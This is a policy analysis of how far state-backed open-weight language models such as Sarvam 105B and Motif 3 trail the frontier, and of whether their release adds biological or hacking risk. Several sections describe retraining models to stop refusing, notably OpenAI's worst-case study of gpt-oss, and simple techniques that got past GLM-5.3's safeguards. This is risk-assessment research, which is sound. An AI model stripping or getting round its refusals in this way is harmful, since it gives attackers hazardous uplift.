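According to Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar, cited in Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, the government's IndiaAI Mission gave about 20 start-ups a 40 percent discount on renting chips. It paid the subsidy to the cloud companies that rented them out rather than directly to Sarvam. This probably explains why published figures for Sarvam's subsidy differ so much. Outlook Business put it at 987 million rupees and India's Press Information Bureau at 2.47 billion. Forty percent of 2.47 billion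 is 988 million, so the larger figure looks like the full price of the chips and the smaller one like the government's share.

Sarvam's subsidised access ended in March 2026, according to Faisal's *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (2026). In June the company raised $234 million from private investors, including $150 million from the Indian technology company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). The government therefore has less influence over Sarvam's next models than it had over Sarvam 105B.

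The mission promised about ten times as much, 9.9 billion rupees, to BharatGen, a consortium of public universities led by IIT Bombay. In February 2026 BharatGen presented Param2, an open model with 17 billion parameters that covers 22 Indian languages. None of its models seems to have a published score on the AA Index or the Epoch Capabilities Index, so their lag behind the frontier is unknown.

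Sarvam launched two models at the India AI Impact Summit on February 18 and promised to release both openly, according to *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (Padmanabhan, 2026). The government's model repository dates the larger one, Sarvam 105B, to March 6. According to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b* (2026), it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 10.3 billion of its roughly 105 billion parameters for each token, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use.

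Sarvam's previous model, Sarvam M, was an adaptation of Mistral Small, from France. The company trained the 105B model from scratch in India on 12 trillion tokens, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. By the usual rule, the main run took:

6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 operations

The subsidy covered six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. If Sarvam had all of them at once and ran them at 35 percent of their peak speed, the main run would have taken about six days. Most of the allocation must have gone to experiments, post-training and other models, or gone unused. South Korea's Motif 3, a far stronger model released a few months later, needed only about a third more computation for its main run. Sarvam's training data and methods therefore probably explain more of its lag than a shortage of chips does.

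### The spring 2026 scores

Sarvam 105B scored 18 on the AA Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Sarvam M had scored 8. The leading closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both scored 57 at the time.

The table compares the best models from four countries as of April 2, 2026, all scored on version 4.0 of the index. Each lag runs to that date rather than to the model's release date.

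| Country | Best score | Early closed model at about that level or above | Lag on April 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 32 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (35), February 2025 | At least 13 months |
| France | 27 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (35), February 2025 | At least 13 months |
| UAE | 24 | OpenAI's o1 (23.7), December 2024 | About 16 months |
| India | 18 | Claude 3 Opus (18.0), March 2024 | About 25 months |

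Points don't convert evenly into months. South Korea was five points ahead of France, but the same closed model had passed both countries' scores. The UAE's six-point lead over India corresponds to about nine months. Closed models improved slowly on this index during most of 2024 and then jumped when developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

France's score was soon out of date because Mistral published Medium 3.5 on April 28. In MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings from June 7, Medium 3.5 scored 39.2, between OpenAI's o3 at 38.4 and o3 Pro at 40.7. That puts it roughly 10 to 12 months behind at release. Mistral's announcement didn't include the information needed to calculate that gap.

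### Working out a two-year lag

The calculation requires closed models' scores from the same version of the index that Artificial Analysis used for Sarvam. The June 7 list predates version 4.1 and gives the same scores as the April article for models in both, such as gpt-oss-120b (33) and INTELLECT-3 (22), so the two sets of scores are comparable.

On that list, GPT-4 scores 12.8 and the first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 14.5. The second version of GPT-4o, released on August 6, 2024, scores 18.6. If the second version were the first closed model to match Sarvam's 18, the lag would be 19 months.

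But the list leaves out most older models from Anthropic and Google. Design for Online's *Claude 3 Opus* (2026) gives that model's index score as 18.0. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on March 4, 2024, and Sarvam's weights came out on March 6, 2026, so the lag was two years and two days.

That precision is misleading, because Artificial Analysis (2026) puts the index's margin of error at plus or minus one point. If Sarvam's true score is slightly above 18.0, Claude 3 Opus no longer matches it, and the next model that does came out months later. Small differences at the bottom of the index may also mean very little. The second version of GPT-4o scores four points higher than the first on this index but one point lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (127 to 128), according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)*. A reasonable estimate of the lag is 19 to 24 months. It could hardly be under 15 months,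 because o1 came out in December 2024 and scored almost six points higher than Sarvam.

Claude 3 Opus came out 14 months before Anthropic first switched on its precautionary biological safeguards, in May 2025, and 23 months before OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking. Sarvam 105B was therefore well short, in general ability, of the first models that prompted these measures.

A constant lag also gives a rough date for when an Indian open model would catch up with those first models:

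| Level of general ability | First closed model | Indian model 19 months behind | Indian model 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precautionary biology rating | May 2025 | December 2026 | May 2027 |
| First precautionary High rating for hacking | February 2026 | September 2027 | February 2028 |

These dates aren't forecasts of a dangerous Indian model, because the ratings were precautionary and general ability is a poor guide to skill in biology or hacking. Still, even a two-year lag is a short delay.

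### What a score of 18 leaves out

Sarvam 105B and Claude 3 Opus have the same total score but very different strengths. On hard academic questions, Sarvam 105B looks much more like Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. The figures for Claude 3 Opus come from Artificial Analysis and Hugging Face, while Sarvam published those in the other two columns, so small differences mean little.

| Test (percent) | Claude 3 Opus | Sarvam 105B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
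|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 48.9 | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3.1 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The lag on GPQA Diamond could therefore be much shorter than two years. It is at least ten months, because OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 81.4 percent in Sarvam's own comparison.

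The best argument for taking Sarvam 105B seriously as a biological risk is weak. It relies on the fact that Claude Sonnet 4 came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic activated its biological safeguards. Anthropic didn't apply those safeguards to Sonnet 4, and a multiple-choice science test provides little evidence of whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

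Sarvam 105B is also unreliable on facts. It scored −60 on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and lets a model decline to answer. A model that answered every question and got 20 percent right would get the same score. Artificial Analysis found that Sarvam rarely declines when it lacks the correct answer. A novice following a dangerous procedure would therefore have trouble telling which of its instructions were made up.

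The evidence on hacking is more reassuring. Sarvam 105B solved 1.5 percent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, while Z.AI's GLM-4.5-Air, an open model of about the same size, solved 20.5 percent. Abu Dhabi's Falcon H1R solved 5 percent with only 7 billion parameters. A model this weak at the command line is very unlikely to carry out a multi-stage attack by itself. It might still help a person with parts of one, since Sarvam AI reports that it scored 45 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

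Sarvam 105B is relatively strong at web search. On BrowseComp, which requires a model to find obscure facts online, Sarvam reports 49.5 percent for its model and 28.3 percent for o4-mini. Gaps in the model's knowledge therefore provide slightly less protection, because a user can connect it to a search tool.

The AA Index is also mostly in English, while Sarvam built the model largely for Indian languages. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government backgrounder, argues that India needs models trained on its own languages and local data. To test the model in these languages, Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages and wrote each translation in both native and Latin script, for a total of 4,840 prompts. With Google's Gemini 3 as the judge, Sarvam 105B's answers won an average of 90 percent of comparisons with other models.

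That is a big win, but Sarvam designed the test and another AI model judged it. Translated English prompts also can't show much about what a model knows about India. Sarvam's later results cast some doubt on the 90 percent figure. In the company's November comparison of the original model with its successor, the original scored only 30.1 points on Sarvam's Indian-language measure, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. The two tests measure different things, but a model that had largely solved Indian languages should have done better on the second.

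### Safety training without hazard tests

Sarvam trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It built a dataset of general and India-specific risks, used automated attacks to find prompts the model failed to refuse, and paired those prompts with safe answers.

Sarvam doesn't appear to have published a test of the model's biological, chemical or hacking ability, with or without its refusals. India's AI Safety Institute, a network of research institutions set up in 2025, doesn't seem to have published such a test of Sarvam 105B or BharatGen's models either.

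The best substitute is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, in which a copy retrained for misuse in biology and hacking stayed below the High thresholds. The released gpt-oss-120b scores 33 on the same version of the index on which Sarvam 105B scores 18, and it beats Sarvam 105B on GPQA Diamond even in Sarvam's own figures (80.1 percent to 78.7). Sarvam 105B would have to be unusually strong in biology or hacking to be more dangerous than the retrained gpt-oss-120b, and nothing in Sarvam's account of the training suggests that it is. It was probably well below both of OpenAI's High thresholds.

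Indian rules don't require developers to test a model before publishing its weights. The AI Governance Guidelines that India's IT ministry published in November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and one of their seven principles favours innovation over restraint. They set no capability threshold.

Saving that effort is sensible for Sarvam 105B. It will be less sensible if Sarvam succeeds with the model of more than a trillion parameters that it announced in July (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). The IndiaAI Mission could ask the developers it sponsors to test a retrained copy of each model before release, which would cost very little compared with the chips.

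### The November 2026 update

On November 22, Sarvam published the weights of an improved version, Sarvam-105B-1711. According to 葉, it averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, up from 42.6, and its Indian-language score was 79.1, up from 30.1. On the same eight tests, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 66.3, according to figures from a user on X that Kanchwala cites.

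According to the model card, the new model's results come from internal tests, and tests of conversation are weak evidence of ability in science or hacking. If the model did match Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite overall, India's lag would have shrunk a lot, since an earlier model in that line, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 33.5 on the June list, almost twice the original Sarvam's score. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* shows no score for Sarvam 105B on version 5.0.1 of the index. Sarvam AI's documentation page, *Sarvam-105B*, says the service now runs on the new weights but still lists the benchmark results from March.

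A compressed version of the update takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia workstation card, while the compressed Motif 3 needs about 160 gigabytes.

Sarvam also offers Indian users models from other developers. Faisal reports that on November 16 the company opened Token Factory, which sells access to eight models, six of them Chinese, running on chips in India. Critics complained that a start-up chosen to build an Indian model was selling foreign ones. Kumar replied that Token Factory runs on chips Sarvam obtained without government support, and that many Indian companies need their data to stay in the country.

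## Whether releases by trailing states add to the danger

Outside China, the best state-backed open models are a few months to about two years behind the closed frontier. No published test places any of them above or below a capability threshold. The table includes two Chinese models for comparison.

| Country | Open model | Lag at release | Closed model matched | Threshold rating of that closed model | Published hazard tests |
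|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably Anthropic's lower biological threshold | Hacking, by Moonshot |
| China | GLM-5.2 | 4 months in hacking | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High for hacking (precautionary) | Hacking, by AISI, CAISI and Irregular; hacking and biology, by SaferAI |
| South Korea | Motif 3 | About 6 months | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No known rating | None |
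| UAE | K2 Horizon 375B | 4 to 9 months | Not identified | Unknown | None |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | Unknown, but longer than that of the best open models | Not identified | Unknown | Hacking, by Mistral |
| India | Sarvam 105B | 19 to 24 months | Claude 3 Opus | Below the thresholds | None |
| Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B | Probably at least 21 months | GPT-3.5 | Below the thresholds | None |

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is missing because it has no known score on a general index. The figure for Kimi's lag comes from Raschka. The rating for Claude Fable 5.1 is inferred from Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic treated as having reached its lower biological threshold in the same month.

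GLM-5.2 is the only model here that testers matched to a closed one in a hazardous field. The other lags describe general ability.

### When each country would match a dangerous model

Adding a developer's lag to the date when a closed model first reached a threshold gives a rough estimate of when that developer will reach it too. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for hacking to GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical, on September 3.

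| Developer | Lag | Match with GPT-5.3-Codex | Match with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open developer, in hacking | 4 to 7 months | June to September 2026 | January to April 2027 |
| South Korea, general ability | 6 months | August 2026 | March 2027 |
| UAE, general ability | 4 to 9 months | June to November 2026 | January to June 2027 |
| India, general ability | 19 to 24 months | September 2027 to February 2028 | April to September 2028 |

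France and Japan have no recent lag to add, so they have no projected date. The first precautionary rating for biology came in May 2025, and adding the lags to that date gives dates that have already passed for every other developer in the table except India's.

All these dates assume that the lag stays constant, but it has recently shrunk. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, which would have put the first open match with GPT-5.3-Codex between August and December 2026, but GLM-5.2 arrived in June. South Korea's best model was at least 13 months behind the frontier in April 2026. At that lag, the country would have reached the February 2026 frontier in March 2027 at the earliest, but Motif 3 had roughly reached it by August 2026, at least in general ability.

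Both matches came early, but two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the next match could easily be late. Astra's ability to attack well-protected systems followed a jump in closed models' hacking ability, and open models may not make the same jump on schedule. Open models have lagged by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, and a lag of that length would move the match with Astra to between May and July 2027.

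### Why a general match isn't a match in hacking or biology

The lag depends on the skill. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind overall than in hacking, but Barry's estimate of the lag in hacking is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag. Epoch AI put open models about seven months behind on a test of working out from photos how to assemble IKEA furniture. Someone who knows only a model's general lag therefore can't tell whether its lag in a hazardous field is longer or shorter.

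A model's general ability is still some evidence of its ability in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models with similar general scores, o4-mini and the open gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, but the two models did about equally well in biology after the researchers trained both to stop refusing.

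The same company trained those two models using much the same methods. A Korean model and a Google model with the same index score have less in common, so the score is a weaker guide to how they compare in biology. Comparing their hazards still requires a hazard test, though the score can be a reason to run one.

### The argument that these releases add little

The argument that another release by a trailing state adds little danger depends on two premises: most state-backed models are below the published thresholds, and where one might not be, people can already download a stronger open model.

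Tse and colleagues accept the basic logic of this argument about marginal risk. They write that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But they also note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

The models in the table are fairly easy to compare in general ability. GLM-5.2 outperformed both Motif 3 and K2 Horizon and was already available when they came out. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored Mistral Large 4. So a criminal who wanted the most capable downloadable model had no reason to choose the Korean, Emirati or French one.

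GLM-5.3, the stronger model, was already a serious hacking risk. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model, in which simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. Mistral published Large 4 two months later, when attackers already had GLM-5.3.

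### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested this kind of reasoning before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open release by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch, and they acted as that team, using OpenAI's own training tools.

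The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, while general ability held up. They then trained one copy on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They compared both copies with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. They also compared the biology copy with three open models of the time, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

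The biology training partly worked. The retrained copy did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The hacking training achieved very little. The retrained copy scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the copy would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

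OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that retraining didn't bring gpt-oss to High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained copy. Both premises of the reassuring argument therefore held for gpt-oss when OpenAI released it.

The study may have overstated or understated how much gpt-oss adds to the danger. The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already get from them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger addition than it was. But they also used little training data and basic tools, and they didn't try teaching gpt-oss the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training, which a real attacker might do.

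OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. The most serious gap METR found was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them with METR.

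This matters because "below o3" meant below a model that was itself near the threshold, though an outsider can't tell how near. o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and METR thought the remaining one, on laboratory procedures, was especially important for the rating.

OpenAI's result applies only to models weaker than gpt-oss. Sarvam 105B and Falcon H1R scored about half as high as gpt-oss on the same version of the AA Index, and LLM-jp-3 172B is older and almost certainly weaker than gpt-oss too. All four Korean competition models score at least as high as o3, and K2 Horizon and Mistral Large 4 are almost certainly stronger than o3. Developers of these six models can use OpenAI's method, but they can't assume its conclusion holds for their models.

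The hacking result is especially out of date. Wallace and colleagues found that the copy mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. Developers have since worked hardest to fix these weaknesses so that they can sell AI agents. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten runs, although the testers used different networks from OpenAI's.

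### Staying behind doesn't keep a model below a threshold

Most state-backed models are below the danger thresholds today, mainly because most of them are small. But if they keep trailing the frontier by the same amount of time, they will still cross the thresholds, but later than frontier models do.

How soon a model crosses a danger threshold depends on the pace of progress, which has been fast in hacking. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured models by how long the hacking tasks they can complete would take a human. The figure rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. Since 2024 it has doubled every 5.7 months, and open models trailed closed ones by about the same interval.

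Open models were therefore about one doubling behind. When the leaders could do three-hour tasks, the best open models could do tasks of about an hour and a half. If both kept improving at the same rate, the open models would be able to do three-hour tasks in less than six months, but by then the leaders would be doing six-hour tasks.

An attacker may be able to get more out of an existing model by letting it use more tokens, without waiting for a better one. In the same study, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when its limit was raised from two million tokens to ten million. That 3.4-fold increase is about 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months at the rate of progress the study found.

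Open models may not benefit as much from a larger budget as frontier models do, and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated network. Where they do benefit, a patient attacker could make up for a lag of several months by spending more, and open models are cheap to run.

A model's small size limits its danger less than it used to. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Wallace and colleagues think it possible that small open models will reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar rate. Switching to compact Falcon models has so far kept TII, Abu Dhabi's state laboratory, far below the thresholds, but a seven-billion-parameter model might not be harmless in a few years.

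### A model can be strong in one hazardous field

A developer that trails overall can catch up in one field by training for it. CAISI measured Z.AI's GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench. Two months later, GLM-5.3 had a reported score of 54.4 percent, and Z.AI had changed only the later stages of training. Differences between the two test setups may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

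Hacking training added almost nothing in OpenAI's study, but Z.AI had a stronger base model and probably trained on far more than the 264 competition challenges OpenAI used. Together, the results suggest that a small team can't easily make a weak model good at hacking, but that a well-equipped developer can do so within months if it starts with a good base model. Several state-backed developers now have such a model.

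A trailing state's release could plausibly add to the danger in biology, because a government could fund a specialised model for good reasons, such as developing vaccines. METR notes that OpenAI's study left out a case of this kind, in which a biology start-up extensively retrains an open model and publishes the weights for others to build on. Such a model could have a mediocre score on the AA Index, which has no test of laboratory biology, and still be the most capable open model in its field, so nobody could argue that a stronger one was already available.

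### If Chinese companies stop publishing

The claim that a stronger open model is already available depends on a few Chinese companies publishing their models. Z.AI's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's stricter licence for Kimi K3 suggest that they are becoming more careful, but both companies still published. According to consensusdrift, Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to its Qwen models, which is a better reason to doubt the claim. China has also proposed export limits on AI technology that generates malware.

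Money could also run out. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open developers would face funding difficulties, perhaps before the end of the year, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later. There was little sign of this by November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models tomorrow, the ones they have already published would remain available. A state-backed release would therefore add little to the danger until it surpassed Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a closed model from September 1, 2026. A state-backed developer with a constant six-month lag would reach that level in March 2027, and one with a nine-month lag would reach it in June. From then on, the developer's releases would be the most capable open models.

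Astra, the first model rated Critical, came out two days after the closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched. A developer that overtook Kimi K3.1 Pro, the last Chinese model, would therefore reach Astra's general level at about the same time. The comparison with Chinese models would stop being reassuring just when a government most needed to know what its own model could do.

However, the trailing developers would probably slow down. Motif relied on published designs from DeepSeek and Qwen. Without new designs to copy, its lag would grow, and a date of March 2027 would be too early.

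### How one release can excuse the next

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose a regulator approves any open model that raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous procedure by at most one percentage point over the best existing open model. If 20% can succeed now, ten successive releases that each add the full point would raise the share to 30%, even though every release met the rule.

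Wallace and colleagues warn of this in their own study and recommend looking at absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases doesn't reach High or Critical "without any clear step change improvements". Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A second limit, measured from a fixed date, would be a simple remedy. In the example, a cap of five novices above the starting level would stop the sixth release.

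This objection applies mostly to developers at the open frontier. A model that is weaker than existing open ones in every respect doesn't raise the level from which a regulator measures the next release. Sarvam 105B used none of the allowance, while Kimi K3.1 Pro used some. A trailing state would start to use it only if it took the lead, overall or in one hazardous field.

Releasing a weak model can still set a political precedent. A government that has published several models without hazard tests and without incident may find it hard to explain why the next one needs them.

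### Defenders and preparation time

Open models also help people protect their systems, because defenders can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own computers without sending details of a breach to another company. Rosenquist's *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* gives Hugging Face's response to its breach as an example. Tse and colleagues agree that open release can strengthen a society's defences, but say the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain access to better models.

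A trailing state-backed model can help defenders more than attackers, even when better open models are available. Many banks, hospitals and ministries won't use a Chinese model or aren't allowed to, so the best open model they can accept may well be Mistral's or a Korean one. Criminals will use a Chinese model if it is better, so the trailing release adds less for them. This is probably the strongest argument for publishing such models, although nobody has measured the size of the difference.

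AISI describes the lag as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can repair systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic used this window when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. They found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

The window closed in less than five months, when Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview in that both can build complete attacks by themselves, while Epoch AI's hacking index ranks it slightly lower. Either way, the state-backed models released afterwards didn't shorten the window, because Z.AI, a Chinese company, had already closed it.

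### National models built on foreign weights

Many national models are adapted from other developers' models. Of the 50 government-backed language-model projects that consensusdrift counted, 40 disclosed how they were building their models. Seventeen of those trained models from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open model, and four did both.

| Base model family | Developer | Times used, out of 36 |
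|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI, United States | 3 |

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Taiwan's TAIDE and Chile's Latam-GPT all build on Llama. Poland's PLLuM and Bulgaria's BgGPT use Mistral's models. Government projects are increasingly using Qwen, with one new project in each quarter of 2025, two of them in Thailand.

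These projects mostly add a language, local knowledge or a government's preferred style to abilities already available in models that anyone could download. Teaching Llama to write good Indonesian is very unlikely to make it better at building cyberattacks. For about half of the projects that disclosed their methods, the original developer made the decision that mattered for safety when it published the base model.

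Adaptation does carry a smaller risk. Tse and colleagues point out that further training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. A flaw in a popular base model also spreads to everything built on it, and the original developer can't make the national projects install a fix. An attacker would probably remove the refusals anyway, so the weakening matters more for ordinary users who come across dangerous advice.

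Models trained from scratch may become more important if Meta and Alibaba keep their best models closed. consensusdrift notes that countries that train and publish their own models would add to the open models available to everyone else, and names Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as aiming for the frontier. Their decisions about what to publish would then matter in the way Meta's did.

### Bans, tests and stronger defences

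The policy debate is mostly about Chinese models, but any general rule on open models would also cover state-backed ones. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

AISI values open models for privacy, reliability and research, including its own research, and doesn't call for a ban. Its best reason for caution is that a release is permanent, so a mistake can't be corrected. It recommends combining several imperfect measures during training, testing and release, and it wants defenders to use the months they have to prepare.

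Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer, mainly by securing their own systems and those of companies. His best reason is that requests for criminal hacking and for legitimate security work look the same unless the user's identity is known, so even good safeguards on closed models let a lot through.

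He is probably right about the abilities GLM-5.3 already has. He is less convincing about Astra's, which no open model is known to have matched. Repairing old systems takes years, so each month before an open model with those abilities is released is useful, even if the release can't be prevented.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Sovereignty is the hardest of these questions for the countries in this comparison, because a ban that kept out dangerous Chinese models could also take away the base models and published designs that smaller countries use to depend less on American companies.

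Tech Policy Press published an argument that a ban could work because American law can reach the main ways people get and run open models. Most people download them from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The argument is good for a model as large as Kimi K3, whose files take up 1.56 terabytes, but weaker for many state-backed models. The compressed Sarvam update fits on a single workstation graphics card, so its users don't need a cloud company or much technical help.

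Interconnects argues that a US ban on open models close to the frontier would fail because training one is cheap compared with running it for millions of users, so another country would train and publish such a model. Motif 3's estimated $15 million computing bill supports the claim that training is cheap.

Defenders of open weights can't fully rely on the argument that other countries would easily replace a banned model while also claiming that trailing states are too weak to matter. A country that could easily replace a banned model can also publish a dangerous one. Both claims can hold only for a limited time, while trailing states can match today's open models but can't yet reach the level that governments fear.

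Nvidia is the most powerful defender of open weights. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in a public statement that open models make advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable, and widely available" and give users more control. Kan and colleagues agree that dependence on a few closed suppliers is a problem, but they also point out Nvidia's commercial interest. Anthropic and OpenAI are buying a growing share of new computing capacity, and Nvidia doesn't want to end up with two main customers, so it benefits when governments buy chips to train their own models.

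Many others share Nvidia's support for open weights. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed an industry letter defending them, according to *Responsibility follows control*. A piece published by Brookings argues against banning Chinese models because bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Mozilla's best examples are uses that large companies neglect, such as speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants without an internet connection.

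None of Mozilla's examples requires a model close to a danger threshold, so a rule that restricted only models above one would not affect them. Some critics of open release propose roughly such a rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he wanted a ban. According to *Responsibility follows control*, he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) also favors mandatory tests, applied equally to Chinese and other models.

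Mandatory tests would need an agreed standard, which doesn't exist yet. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no common rule for when or how to publish an advanced model. It proposes tiers that let developers release a model more openly the better they can show that its risk is low. Tse and colleagues suggest steps between closed and open release, such as limiting downloads to approved users. A state that funds a model could require such a step in the contract without waiting for an international agreement.

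Small developers can reasonably object to the cost of this testing. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget in dollars. A test at the top of that range, about $10 million, would use almost 3 percent of the budget for South Korea's $350 million programme, but would equal about two-thirds of what Motif spent on computing for Motif 3. Removing a model's refusals and running existing tests on it would cost far less, but a company of Motif's size would need the state to pay for the full test.
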